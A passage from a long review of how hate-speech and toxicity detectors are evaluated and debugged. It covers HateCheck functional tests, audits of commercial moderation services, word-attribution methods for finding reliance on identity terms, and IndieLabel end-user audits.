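The choice of label even determines whether the detector was right about the participant's other sentence, "I genuinely hope you just don't wake up tomorrow". RECAST's detector scored it 2%, which looks like a serious error. Under HateCheck's definition of hate speech, a low score would be correct, because the sentence doesn't attack anyone as a member of a protected group. The football comment, "You idiot, that was a brilliant goal", would also count as non-hateful, with or without the compliment, so HateCheck can't show whether a detector recognises a friendly insult.

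The number of examples also matters because it lets a developer estimate how often RECAST's detector makes this mistake. The developer could run HateCheck's 100 examples of harmless profanity through the detector and count how many it flags. The mistake the participant found would be common if the detector flagged 60 of them and rare if it flagged two. The developer should also write some examples of affectionate profanity, because some of HateCheck's sentences are about other things, such as forgotten keys.

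The threshold also affects the rate. Perspective might have done better on negated hate and counter-speech with a threshold above 50%, but Röttger and colleagues report results only for 50%. The participant's sentence would be flagged at almost any threshold.

### What a pass leaves open

Röttger and colleagues warn that good results show only the absence of particular weaknesses. Ribeiro and colleagues make the same point about fairness. The commercial services they tested correctly treated sentences such as "I am a [IDENTITY] woman" as neutral, which showed only that the services were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests". A detector could pass the test sentence "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die" and still fail on a sarcastic version of the same thought.

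HateCheck leaves out many of the cases that cause arguments in real moderation. The team excluded humour because people disagree about which jokes are hateful; one interviewee called it "a value judgment thing". This was a sensible choice for a test that needs correct answers, but it makes the test easier than moderating real posts. Each sentence also appears without the earlier conversation or any information about the writer. This is a particular problem for reclaimed slurs, because whether they are hateful depends heavily on who is speaking.

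HateCheck's tests don't reflect how common each type of sentence is. Suppose a general forum receives 10,000 comments a day, and 20 of them quote hate speech to condemn it. At Perspective's failure rate of 84.4%, the forum would wrongly flag about 17 of them. An anti-racism charity whose page received 2,000 such comments would wrongly flag about 1,688. This is probably the most urgent fault to fix in a detector for the charity, while the forum may have bigger problems. Both would get the same percentage from HateCheck, so they would need to count their own comments of this type to estimate how many would be wrongly flagged.

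### Other languages

*Multilingual HateCheck* extends the tests to ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish, and contains 36,582 cases. Native speakers adapted the English sentences instead of translating them literally, and three annotators checked each case. The team dropped the tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalents.

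Röttger and colleagues trained a multilingual model on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese posts. It scored a macro-F1 of 0.85 on ordinary Spanish test data but only 0.70 on the Spanish functional tests. Its accuracy on counter-speech that quotes hate ranged from 10% in Arabic to 61% in Polish. The Polish result is less impressive because the model also missed nearly a third of the open expressions of hate in Polish, more than in any other language. Perspective offered its identity-attack score in only three of the ten languages, and the team's model outperformed it in all three.

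*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) covers Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Local experts consulted each country's laws before choosing which groups to include. People living with HIV, for example, appear in the tests for the Philippines and Vietnam but not in those for Indonesia or Thailand. Three native speakers had to agree on each of the 13,579 validated cases. The models performed worst on slang and also did poorly on implied hatred and counter-speech. The poor results on counter-speech suggest that the problem the NGO staff described isn't limited to English.

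Training on more English data won't necessarily help. In *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), a model did worse on the non-English functional tests after extensive English-only training than before, and the size of the drop varied from test to test.

### Five commercial services in 2024

The most thorough recent check of commercial detectors used collections of posts and machine-written sentences instead of HateCheck. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw between March and August 2024. They used four datasets, each with equal numbers of hateful and acceptable texts. Of these, the table shows Civil Comments, which contains fairly long, openly abusive comments, and ToxiGen, which contains mostly implied hatred.

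| Service | Civil Comments: hateful texts missed | Civil Comments: acceptable texts flagged | ToxiGen: hateful texts missed | ToxiGen: acceptable texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8.1% | 7.5% | 51.9% | 7.2% |
| Google Natural Language | 1.8% | 58.4% | 35.5% | 39.1% |
| Microsoft Azure | 28.1% | 20.4% | 63.9% | 16.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 25.6% | 17.1% | 33.2% | 5.6% |
| Perspective | 20.9% | 3.3% | 75.4% | 1.2% |

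OpenAI's 33.2% is probably a mistake. The paper also gives an accuracy of 70.3% for OpenAI on ToxiGen, which would mean it missed about 54% of the hateful texts. The other figures are consistent with their published accuracies.

All five services had trouble with implied hatred, and Google's flagged many acceptable texts. On a ToxiGen subset about Jewish people, with 200 hateful and 200 acceptable texts, it flagged 385 of the 400, including at least 185 of the acceptable ones.

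On ToxiGen, Perspective seems to have had the opposite problem from the one it had on HateCheck, since it missed three-quarters of the hateful texts and rarely flagged an acceptable one. The threshold explains part of this. Perspective scored a random hateful text higher than a random acceptable one 83% of the time, but most of the hateful texts still fell below the threshold. Hartmann and colleagues reasonably criticise most of the companies for giving customers little guidance on choosing a threshold.

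Two members of the team also read samples of the errors to work out their causes. Counter-speech made up 6% to 9% of each service's false positives, and reclaimed language up to 10%, so both problems still existed in 2024. However, like the percentages in van Aken and colleagues' error analysis, these are shares of the errors, not failure rates, so they can't be compared with HateCheck's results.

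The audit found that the services relied heavily on identity terms to flag content. HateCheck's harmless sentences can also reveal this reliance, but fixing it requires looking inside the model or changing its training.

### Language models since 2025

Language models have become much better at HateCheck, though not steadily. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested three older models with several definitions of hate speech. On counter-speech that quotes hate speech, Llama-3 was wrong an average of 94% of the time, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%. Perspective had been wrong 84% of the time in 2020, so switching to a language model had not solved the problem.

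*Same Sentence, Different Construct* tested four newer models in September 2026, all from Chinese companies, and each had a balanced accuracy above 95%. Perspective's would have been about 69% in 2020. One of the four, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, misclassified 27 of the 173 sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it. Perspective had misclassified 146 of them.

The improvement is probably real, although HateCheck's sentences have been public for years and newer models may have been trained on them. Results also depend on how a developer prompts the model. *xList-Hate* (2026) had language models answer a checklist of questions about a text instead of directly classifying it, and all but the smallest model did better on HateCheck and on every other dataset tested.

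Some of the remaining errors depend on how hate speech is defined. All four models misclassified the same 26 cases, and 24 of these were abuse of individuals or of unprotected targets, such as "You are human garbage." HateCheck labels this abuse non-hateful, but the models classified it as hate speech. A platform that aims to remove offensive language in general would want it flagged.

The errors about women are harder to excuse. For each template, the team compared a model's error on the sentence about one group with its average error on the same sentence about the other six:

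excess error = average over templates of (error for this group − average error for the other six groups)

For hateful sentences about women, the excess was 8.3 percentage points for the model Hy4, 4.4 for DeepSeek, and 1.6 or less for the other two models. An ordinary dataset could hardly have shown this so clearly, because real abuse of women differs from abuse of other groups in wording as well as target.

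The team also asked the models for reasons. Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand [IDENTITY] like you" as personal dislike of an individual when it was about women, and as hate speech when it was about trans people. Its reasons showed this kind of contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the version about women but caught at least one other. Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the instructions, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, didn't significantly reduce the gap. It also made Hy4 miss 13 more hateful sentences about immigrants, on the grounds that the definition doesn't mention them.

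These reasons may not reflect how the model reached its decisions, but they show that it applied different standards to the same sentence. A person who reported the sentence about women would see only one reason, that the sentence expressed personal dislike, and might well find that reason convincing.

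## Word attributions as a debugging tool: reliance on identity terms

HateCheck can show that a detector wrongly flags harmless sentences about particular identity groups, but not which words led to the error. Developers can investigate this with word attributions, the same kind of score that RECAST shows to authors. By averaging these scores over a whole test set, researchers have found detectors that treat a group's name alone as a sign of hate, and have partly corrected this through training. Attributions are less reliable for finding faults that nobody suspects.

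### Why "I am a gay man" scored as toxic

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes early Jigsaw detectors that gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (Jiang and Vosoughi, 2020) lists Perspective API's scores from August 2017 as 0.20 for "I am a man" and 0.57 for "I am a gay man". Deleting "gay" therefore lowers the score by 0.37, which is the word's attribution under the deletion method.

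The cause was an imbalance in the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In the test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training comments had the same share, then:

P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

A comment containing the word was thus about six times as likely to be toxic as the average comment. A model with no other information about a comment would minimise its training penalty by scoring it 0.58. Most comments contain other clues, but "I am a gay man" has hardly any, and its short length also raises its score because toxic comments tend to be short. The model can make this error even if the annotators label every comment correctly, because the training data contains too few harmless comments with the word for it to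 learn that the context matters.

Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected terms harmlessly, matching them to the existing comments by length. They then tested the detector on 77,000 template sentences, such as "I am a [IDENTITY] person, ask me anything", and measured how unevenly it treated the terms:

unevenness = sum over terms t of |FPR − FPR_t|

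Here FPR is the share of all harmless sentences that the detector wrongly flags, and FPR_t is the share for sentences with term t. The sum fell by 29%, from 74.13 to 52.94. Adding the same number of random Wikipedia passages didn't help, so the improvement came from the harmless uses of the terms. The detector's ability to rank toxic comments above acceptable ones barely changed. But most of the unevenness remained, and the team had to write the list of terms by hand, which it hoped later work would automate.

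### Scoring a word apart from its neighbours

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, looked for the same fault inside the model. They trained BERT detectors on text from two sites with a lot of hate speech. They used 24,353 training posts (2,027 hateful) from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, and 7,896 sentences (1,059 hateful) from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum.

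Deleting a word and rescoring the text doesn't quite answer their question. In "[IDENTITY] people are parasites", the group's name should matter, because the sentence is hateful only in combination with it. The developer wants to know whether the name also raises the score among harmless words. A method called sampling and occlusion (SOC) estimates this by changing the neighbours:

1. Hide the words around the name and have a language model fill the gaps with other plausible words, such as "[IDENTITY] families are moving house".
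2. Score this version, then blank out the name and score it again.
3. Repeat with other fillings and average the differences.

In symbols, the contribution of a word w in a text x is:

φ(w) = average over sampled contexts of [s(x) − s(x without w)]

Here s is the detector's raw score for "hate" minus its raw score for "not hate", before it converts them into a probability. In an invented example, three fillings give differences of 2.1, 1.7 and 2.2, so φ is their average, 2.0. The name pushes the detector towards "hate" whatever surrounds it.

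Kennedy and colleagues averaged φ for each word over the Gab test posts and ranked the words by that average. Slurs ranked highest, as they should, but the top 20 also included ordinary names for religions and ethnic groups, and the word "mosques".

The list also contained some stranger words, "nitrous", "nihon" and "niro", which begin with the same two letters as a slur at the top of the list. BERT splits unfamiliar words into fragments, so the detector may have been reacting to a shared fragment. A developer would be unlikely to think of testing for this in advance.

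### Adding the score to the training loss

Once developers know that a detector relies on group names, they can make this reliance costly during training. Kennedy and colleagues added a term to the usual penalty L′:

L = L′ + α × (sum of φ(w)² over the group names w in the text)

The number α sets the strength of the new term. With α = 0.1, a group name with φ = 2.0 adds 0.4 to the loss, while one with φ = 0.5 adds 0.025. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the names matter less on their own. The detector can still use a name together with other words, because SOC averages over different neighbours. Training took about four times as long.

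To measure false positives, the team collected 12,500 New York Times articles containing any of 25 group terms, which it had picked from the most influential words in a simpler model. It assumed that none of the articles were hateful, apart from quotations, so every flag counted as a mistake. These are the averages of ten training runs on the Gab data:

| Version of the detector | News articles wrongly flagged | Hateful Gab posts caught | F1 on Gab |
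|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.2% | 66.8% | 67.9 |
| Group names deleted from all texts | 10.2% | 60.1% | 63.4 |
| Penalty with α = 0.1 | 16.8% | 69.0% | 69.5 |
| Penalty with α = 1.0 | 9.9% | 69.4% | 66.7 |

The stronger penalty more than halved the false positives. The changes in F1 are small compared with the variation between runs, so the penalty seems to have had little effect on overall performance on Gab. Deleting the names also reduced false positives, but the detector missed more hate speech.

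On Stormfront, the share of news articles wrongly flagged fell from 7.7% to 4.6% with the stronger penalty. This result is less certain, because when Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021) repeated the experiments in *Reproducibility Report*, the same penalty raised false positives slightly, from 8.1% to 9.1%. On Gab, false positives in their experiments fell from 29.5% to 25.4% with the weaker penalty, and F1 rose. The method probably helps when a detector relies heavily on group names, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

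Kennedy and colleagues ranked the words again after adding the penalty. The group names fell, and words such as "poisoned" and "blamed" rose, which the team takes as a sign that the detector had learned more general features of hate speech. That may be partly right, but "stayed" also climbed 5,606 places into the top 20. Since "stayed" has no obvious link to hate, the detector may have replaced one accidental pattern with another.

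### From explanation to error analysis

A RECAST user sees attributions for one comment and can change that comment. Kennedy and colleagues also started from attributions, but they averaged them over many texts. They also compared the detector's decisions with known labels to get an error rate, which attributions alone don't provide, then changed the model and measured its errors again.

The labels are essential because an attribution can't show whether relying on a word is a mistake. "Idiot" would probably have a high average attribution in most toxicity detectors, and it should, since people mostly use it as an insult. A penalty on "idiot" might stop the detector from flagging "You idiot, that was a brilliant goal", but the detector would then miss real insults. Before adding a penalty, the developer would have to measure the error rate on both acceptable and offensive comments containing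 the word. Group names are easier because developers can decide beforehand that a name alone should never count as evidence of hate.

Kennedy and colleagues tested two attribution methods with BERT, SOC and a simpler one that blanks out the word without changing its neighbours. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested 16 variants on BERT-type detectors and on language models that they prompted to detect hate speech. For each comment, they swapped the group's name for the names of other groups and recorded how far the probability of the original decision moved:

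unfairness(x) = |f(x) − average of f(x with another group's name)|

They then checked whether comments with high unfairness also had high attributions on the group's name. For BERT and racial groups, the correlation reached 0.66 using the size of deletion scores, regardless of sign. For Qwen3-4B, a small language model, the best correlation was only 0.32. The paper calls the best methods effective for both models. That is generous for Qwen, because a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in unfairness.

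A more basic objection is that a developer who knows which names to check can swap them and rescore the comments directly, which often takes less computation than attributions. When Wang and colleagues tried to pick the fairest of several models, they found that measuring unfairness directly on a few hundred comments was more dependable than any attribution method.

Attributions were more useful as training penalties. Most penalties reduced differences between groups in how often the detector missed toxic comments, usually with little loss of accuracy. But a penalty can narrow the gap in one kind of error and widen it in another. In one test with integrated gradients, the gap in missed comments between the two racial groups fell from 8.9 to 2.1 percentage points, while the gap in false positives rose from 1.0 to 3.3.

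Penalising an attribution can also make it a worse measure, much as RECAST's toxicity score became less informative once writers tried to lower it. When Wang and colleagues penalised attention to group names, attention became much less useful for detecting the unfair decisions that remained, although deletion scores still worked. A developer should therefore retest the model with a different method from the one used in training, preferably by counting errors.

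### Explicit words and indirect toxicity

Detectors also rely too heavily on words other than group names. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy: An Explainability-Driven Analysis of Harmful Content Detection*, studied a BERT-type detector they had trained on 20,000 news-site comments. It was 94% accurate on 4,000 test comments, though flagging nothing would have been 92% accurate. The detector missed 120 of the 316 toxic comments and wrongly flagged 118 acceptable ones, so more than a third of its flags were wrong.

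Dhara and Sheth computed Shapley values and integrated gradients for selected comments. In correctly flagged comments, the Shapley values were concentrated on explicit insults. In the false positives they examined, a single swear word or political term often seemed to decide the outcome. In one, the commenter sarcastically accused Hillary Clinton of looking down on the "deplorable masses". When toxicity was indirect or rhetorical, the attributions were weak and spread over many words.

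These patterns are plausible, and they fit the tests in which commercial detectors missed implied hatred. But the study does not amount to an error analysis, because Dhara and Sheth chose representative cases instead of analysing all 238 errors. A reader therefore can't tell how many of the 118 false positives depended on a single word. They could have found out by deleting the highest-scoring word from each false positive and counting how many flags disappeared. They also didn't test whether the attributions were faithful.

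The missed comments are harder to debug. If a detector fails to recognise an insinuation, there may be no word to highlight, because none raised the toxicity score much. Weak attributions don't show what knowledge the detector lacks, only that it found little evidence of toxicity, which the developer already knew from the low score.

### Faults that nobody is looking for

In all of this work, the researchers more or less knew what they were looking for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when a developer doesn't know this. They trained image models with deliberate faults. One model learned to judge the age of bones in X-rays partly from a hospital tag that the team had added to the images from one age group. Other faults involved stripes or a blurred background.

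If a developer already suspected that a model relied on the tag, heatmaps of images containing the tag could confirm it. Even then, the heatmaps gave false alarms. The researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For simple gradients, similarity averaged 0.65 when the model used the tag and 0.56 when it didn't. The researchers had difficulty detecting reliance on the blur with these methods, even when they knew about it.

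The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, how strongly they would recommend a model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The models classified dog breeds. These are the median answers of people who didn't know what fault to expect:

| Explanation | Sound model | Faulty model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 |
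| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations were effective, because no group's median answer was a clear rejection. This seems slightly too harsh. People with heatmaps or concept scores rated the faulty model lower than the sound one, so they apparently noticed a difference. But an answer of 3 wouldn't keep a faulty model out of a hospital. When the researchers warned participants about possible faults, only the concept scores led to a rejection, with a median of 2.

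Attribution may work better on text than on images, because a word is a natural unit to highlight and count. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted artificial words into training texts, including Wikipedia comments, so that a particular word always determined the label. They then checked how often each attribution method ranked that word first. With BERT on toxic comments, ranking words by gradient size put it first 99% of the time. Integrated gradients did so between 16% and 69% of the time, depending on the settings.

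The results depended heavily on small details. The gradient for each word is a list of numbers, and the successful method measured their overall magnitude. Averaging the numbers instead, which lets positive and negative values cancel out, reduced the success rate to under 45%. With an older recurrent network, the ranking of methods reversed. The best version of integrated gradients found every planted word, while gradient magnitude found only 37%. The diffuse integrated gradients that Dhara and Sheth reported may therefore be partly due to the method rather than the detector.

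This is good evidence that attributions can put an unknown faulty word at the top of the list, but nobody tested whether developers would recognise it as a fault. A group's name in a hostile comment can be harder to recognise as a fault than an artificial symbol, because it can look like a good reason for a flag. Averaging attributions over many texts should help, as it did with "nitrous", because a harmless word looks odd in a list of slurs.

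Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a direct reply to Adebayo and colleagues, that explanations contain more information than people can see. They trained 100 faulty and 100 sound image models for each planted fault, then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart from their explanations alone. With heatmaps, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on models it hadn't seen, compared with 50% for guessing. But it had learned from models with the same fault. A developer who could supply such examples would already know what was wrong, so the result doesn't give developers a way to find unknown faults.

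Developers can also search for such faults without attributions. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, have a language model read training texts without their labels and propose simple patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. Their program keeps the patterns that are statistically associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. It then checks whether the detector overpredicts that label when the pattern is present but the label is wrong. Finally, another language model edits the pattern out of some texts while trying to preserve their meaning, and the program measures the change:

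Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

A clear average fall suggests that the detector uses the pattern. This check matters because models trained on the same data can learn different shortcuts. In a test on logical relations between sentences, BERT used some patterns that a similar model, RoBERTa, did not use.

Ravuru and Srivastava then used the patterns to retrain part of a toxicity detector on more balanced examples. They measured its accuracy separately on toxic and acceptable comments about each of eight groups. The lowest of these 16 accuracies was 70.1%, the same as when researchers used human labels of the groups each comment mentioned. That is impressive for a method that needs no such labels, but the detector still misclassified about three in ten comments in the worst category. The search also covers only patterns that someone can write as a line of code, so it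 is unlikely to find a detector's errors on sarcastic comments.

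## IndieLabel: audits led by people without technical training

IndieLabel is a web tool that lets people who can't program compare their own opinions with a detector's scores on thousands of comments. It falls between explanation tools for users and error-analysis tools for developers, because its users are people whose posts a detector might score, but they collect evidence about whole groups of comments, as a developer would. Auditing a system usually means feeding it inputs and studying its outputs without seeing inside it. Lam, Gordon and colleagues built IndieLabel for *End-User Audits* (2022) because expert auditors test only for the faults they think of, and other people come across faults that wouldn't occur to an expert.

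In 2020, Twitter users found that the site's automatic image cropping tended to focus on white faces and on women. Twitter had apparently tested the software for racial and gender bias before releasing it and found none, according to Lam, Pan and colleagues in *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*. The cropping fault was visible in ordinary use, but a detector's treatment of a dialect or topic is harder to see because each commenter sees only what happens to their own comments.

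### From 20 ratings to a report

Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes how a person uses IndieLabel to audit Perspective API:

1. The auditor rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The comments cover the whole range, with extra ones near the line between toxic and acceptable.
2. IndieLabel trains a model to predict how this person would rate a much larger set of comments, which takes about 30 seconds. The auditor can rate more comments to improve the predictions.
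3. The auditor chooses a topic from a menu or creates one from a list of words, such as "idiot", "dumb" and "stupid". A chart shows where Perspective agrees with the predicted ratings for that topic and where it doesn't.
4. The auditor reads the comments behind the chart, selects some as evidence, and adds notes on why they are or aren't toxic. The result is a report for the developers.

An audit of several topics takes about half an hour. Without the predictions, the auditor would have to rate every comment by hand. At ten seconds per comment, roughly the pace of the crowdworkers in Carton and colleagues' experiment, 5,000 comments would take nearly 14 hours.

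Errudite does a similar job for developers, but it needs labelled comments and a query language. IndieLabel uses predicted opinions instead of labels and a list of words instead of a query. The chart includes agreements as well as disagreements, so the auditor can see whether Perspective gets most of a topic wrong or only the few comments that prompted the suspicion. However, a list of words is a crude way to define a group, because a topic built from "idiot", for example, would mix friendly insults with hostile ones.

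### Predicting one person's ratings

The predictions come from collaborative filtering, which online shops use to recommend films and books. It assumes that people who have agreed about some things will agree about others. IndieLabel therefore needs each annotator's ratings of the comments in the detector's training data, not just the majority verdict.

In a made-up example, an auditor and two earlier raters have scored three comments from 0 (not at all toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The auditor hasn't seen a fourth comment.

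| Comment | Auditor | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Shut up, you clown, see you Sunday" | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Swearing about a late bus | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| "[IDENTITY] people should know their place" | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| "You idiot, that was a brilliant goal" | ? | 0 | 4 |

A simple method gives each rater a weight that shrinks as their average difference from the auditor, d, grows:

weight = 1 / (1 + d)

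Rater A differs from the auditor by an average of 1/3 of a point and gets a weight of 0.75. Rater B differs by 3 points and gets 0.25. The prediction for the football comment is then:

(0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 4) / (0.75 + 0.25) = 1

The plain average of the two raters would be 2. If a rating of 2 or more counts as toxic, the average rater objects to the comment but this auditor probably doesn't. The detector scored the comment 0.86 and flagged it, so the chart would show it as a likely false positive for this auditor. IndieLabel trains a model on many raters instead of using this formula, but relies on the same assumption.

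### What 17 auditors found

Lam and colleagues tested IndieLabel with 17 people without a technical background. The participants independently found faults in Perspective that formal audits had already reported. They also found that it missed veiled forms of hate that perpetuate stigma and wrongly flagged slurs that communities have reclaimed. Some participants thought it flagged too many comments about sensitive subjects such as race and sexual assault.

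Lam and colleagues call these problems "underreported", which is more accurate than Stanford HAI's claim that nobody had flagged some of them before. HateCheck already included reclaimed slurs because of its interviews with NGO staff, and Perspective failed most of those cases.

Hartmann and colleagues' 2024 audit also found that Perspective often missed implied hatred, so IndieLabel's participants had noticed a real weakness. Their sessions were far shorter than that audit, which used millions of queries. This overlap is encouraging, and I find it more persuasive than any rating of how useful the tool felt. Still, a sample of 17 people is too small to show how often end users' suspicions turn out to be right, or how much they would miss.

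The participants sometimes disagreed, for example about a slur for people with an intellectual disability. Some objected only when a commenter used it to insult somebody, while others considered the word ableist and wanted it kept out of their communities. A detector that flagged every use would be too strict for the first group and correct for the second.

### When the predicted opinion is wrong

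A chart of disagreements is only as accurate as the predictions used to make it. Stanford HAI reports that 20 ratings were enough to train the model. That may be enough to find topics worth a closer look, but predicting one person's opinion of a single comment is difficult.

Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, measured how difficult it is to predict one person's toxicity ratings. They used sentences that people rated from 0 to 4, with 20 ratings per person, about as many as an IndieLabel auditor gives. Their best model missed a person's rating by an average of 0.75 points when it had only the text. Adding the person's other ratings reduced the error to 0.66, and also adding survey answers and demographic details reduced it to 0.61. Their version of collaborative filtering did worse, with an error of 0.79 when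 given all the available information, hardly better than the 0.81 of the model they started from.

These models aren't IndieLabel's, so the figures don't measure its accuracy. They suggest that a "personal" prediction based on 20 ratings mostly reflects what people in general think of the text. An error of 0.6 or 0.7 points matters most near the line between toxic and acceptable, where it can reverse the verdict.

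Searching for disagreements makes the problem worse. Suppose an auditor would really disagree with the detector about 100 of 1,000 comments, and the model predicts the auditor's verdict correctly 80% of the time, whether or not the two disagree. It finds 80 of the real disagreements. It also gets 20% of the other 900 comments wrong, and each of those mistakes looks like another disagreement:

80 / (80 + 180) = 31%

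The chart would show 260 disagreements, but fewer than a third would be real. An auditor who reported the total would be counting their own model's mistakes as the detector's.

Reading the comments partly solves this, because the auditor can reject obviously wrong predictions. But picking a few good examples doesn't correct the total. The auditor would do better to read a random sample of 50 from the 260. If 15 were real disagreements, the estimate for the whole set would be about 78. That estimate would still leave out the 20 disagreements the model missed. To estimate those, the auditor would also have to sample the comments where the chart shows agreement.

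Averaging the predictions for a topic partly cancels out random errors, but not errors that all lean the same way. If hardly any of the earlier raters use the auditor's dialect, the model has few similar people to learn from and will probably predict ratings close to the majority's opinion. The chart could then show agreement where the auditor would have objected. People with the most unusual knowledge may therefore get the least accurate predictions, so they have more reason than others to rate extra comments or check the results by hand.

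### Whose opinion counts

Even a perfect prediction of an auditor's ratings would only show what one person thinks. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. Two honest auditors could therefore disagree about whether the same scores are too high or too low.

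Lam said in an interview with Stanford HAI that an audit should inform the developer's decision, but the developer should still make it. Auditors have a clear argument for changing the detector when they agree that it is failing. If they disagree, the developer learns that there is a choice to make and can decide openly "where they want their system to align". Lam also thinks developers should be more deliberate about who they are designing for.

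This answer seems right but incomplete. Any detector already follows somebody's idea of toxicity, and its developers may never have chosen whose. But the answer leaves the final decision to the company, which can read a careful report on reclaimed slurs and decide that fixing the problem costs too much.

Mitchell Gordon, one of IndieLabel's creators, has also worked on "jury learning", which builds such a choice into the detector itself. The people running the detector choose which kinds of annotators should decide, and a model predicts those annotators' individual judgements. Stanford HAI reports that content moderators in a test chose juries that were more diverse than the full set of annotators, and 14% of the decisions about toxicity changed. The choice of jury therefore matters, but there is no neutral jury to compare the new decisions with, so the test can't establish whether they were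 better.

A developer needs more than one auditor to estimate an error rate. Ten people from the affected community could each judge the same 100 comments without seeing the detector's scores. If nine of them considered a flagged comment harmless, the developer could reasonably count it as a false positive. If they split five to five, the developer should record the disagreement separately instead of counting the flag as right or wrong.

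### What developers can use

*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022), an interview and design study with people who work on AI products, gives three reasons companies want reports from users. Practitioners wanted to understand how users experience harmful behaviour, find what their own teams had overlooked, and collect evidence to argue for fairness work inside their companies. If a developer already suspects that the detector handles a dialect badly, for example, a report from the people affected could help persuade a manager to pay for the repair.

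Fixing the problems users report is harder, and practitioners in the same study struggled to draw conclusions they could act on from the reports. For example, a developer can't get an error rate from a complaint sent through a form like RECAST's.

Suppose that an IndieLabel auditor investigates friendly insults in football discussions, and the topic contains 200 comments, of which the detector flags 130. The auditor reads 50 of the 130, chosen at random, and considers 46 of them friendly. A useful report would give those numbers and estimate that the detector wrongly flags about 120 of the 200 comments. It would also include:

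- the comments themselves, with the detector's scores, the threshold and the date;
- the words that define the topic, so that the developer can find the same group again;
- which verdicts came from the auditor and which from the prediction model;
- a note on what the comments mean to the people who write them.

With the numbers, the developer can rank the fault against others and measure it again after retraining. The note may be just as valuable, because it can give the developer a place to start looking for the cause. If the auditor explains that teammates often say "idiot" after a good move, the developer could check whether annotators saw these comments without the surrounding conversation. The auditor doesn't have to identify the cause, which would take rewriting experiments or access to the training data.

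The report also has to reach someone who can change the detector. Lam would like platforms to let people from different communities audit a new system before its release and send their reports straight to its developers. If a company refuses, an outside organisation can host the audit, but it needs a suitable dataset and must rely on public pressure, which sometimes works. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) cites audits by ordinary users that led large technology companies to change an algorithm or stop using it.

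The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit, put a public version of IndieLabel online and let people submit reports to its AI Vulnerability Database. The database keeps a permanent record of reported findings, but nobody is obliged to fix them. The app's Hugging Face page was last updated in April 2025 and gives its status as "sleeping", which means it has shut down until somebody opens it. Perspective closes this month, so its developers will make few further repairs. The method could still work for a newer detector if its developers release individual annotators' ratings or somebody collects new ones.

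### Choosing auditors and keeping them sceptical

The choice of auditors affects what an audit can find. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a design study with educators in Hawai'i, notes that practitioners often recruit auditors through crowdworking sites, which may not produce the best results. It also argues that researchers have paid too little attention to tools for specific communities and the harms they experience. For example, a hundred randomly chosen crowdworkers might include nobody who could recognise a slur that a small community has reclaimed.

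Auditors can also trust a system too much. Rezk (2026) describes workshops in which people without technical training audited search systems. When results looked more convincing, participants examined them less critically and failed to notice that someone had manipulated them. IndieLabel sensibly guards against this by having auditors state their own opinions before they explore where Perspective differs. Its chart could still make the predictions seem more certain than they are. Rezk's participants also wanted to see the data and logic behind the results, and to have some recourse. IndieLabel shows only a detector's scores, so it provides little of this.

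A researcher in the University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* suggests that companies could use participatory auditing as a selling point, since a diverse range of people would have vetted the product. This might give companies a reason to pay for audits, but it could equally lead them to prefer friendly auditors and easy topics. Companies that advertise their audits in this way should therefore provide the reports and a list of the remaining faults.

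Another weakness of a dataset audit is that auditors mostly judge strangers' comments. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a system for auditing language models that instead collects people's real exchanges with a model, what they were trying to do, and whether they thought the exchange had worked. A similar audit of a detector could begin with posts the auditors wrote themselves, since they would know what they had meant. But they would need to share those posts and probably some of the surrounding conversation, which many people would refuse to do.

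### Looking without rating

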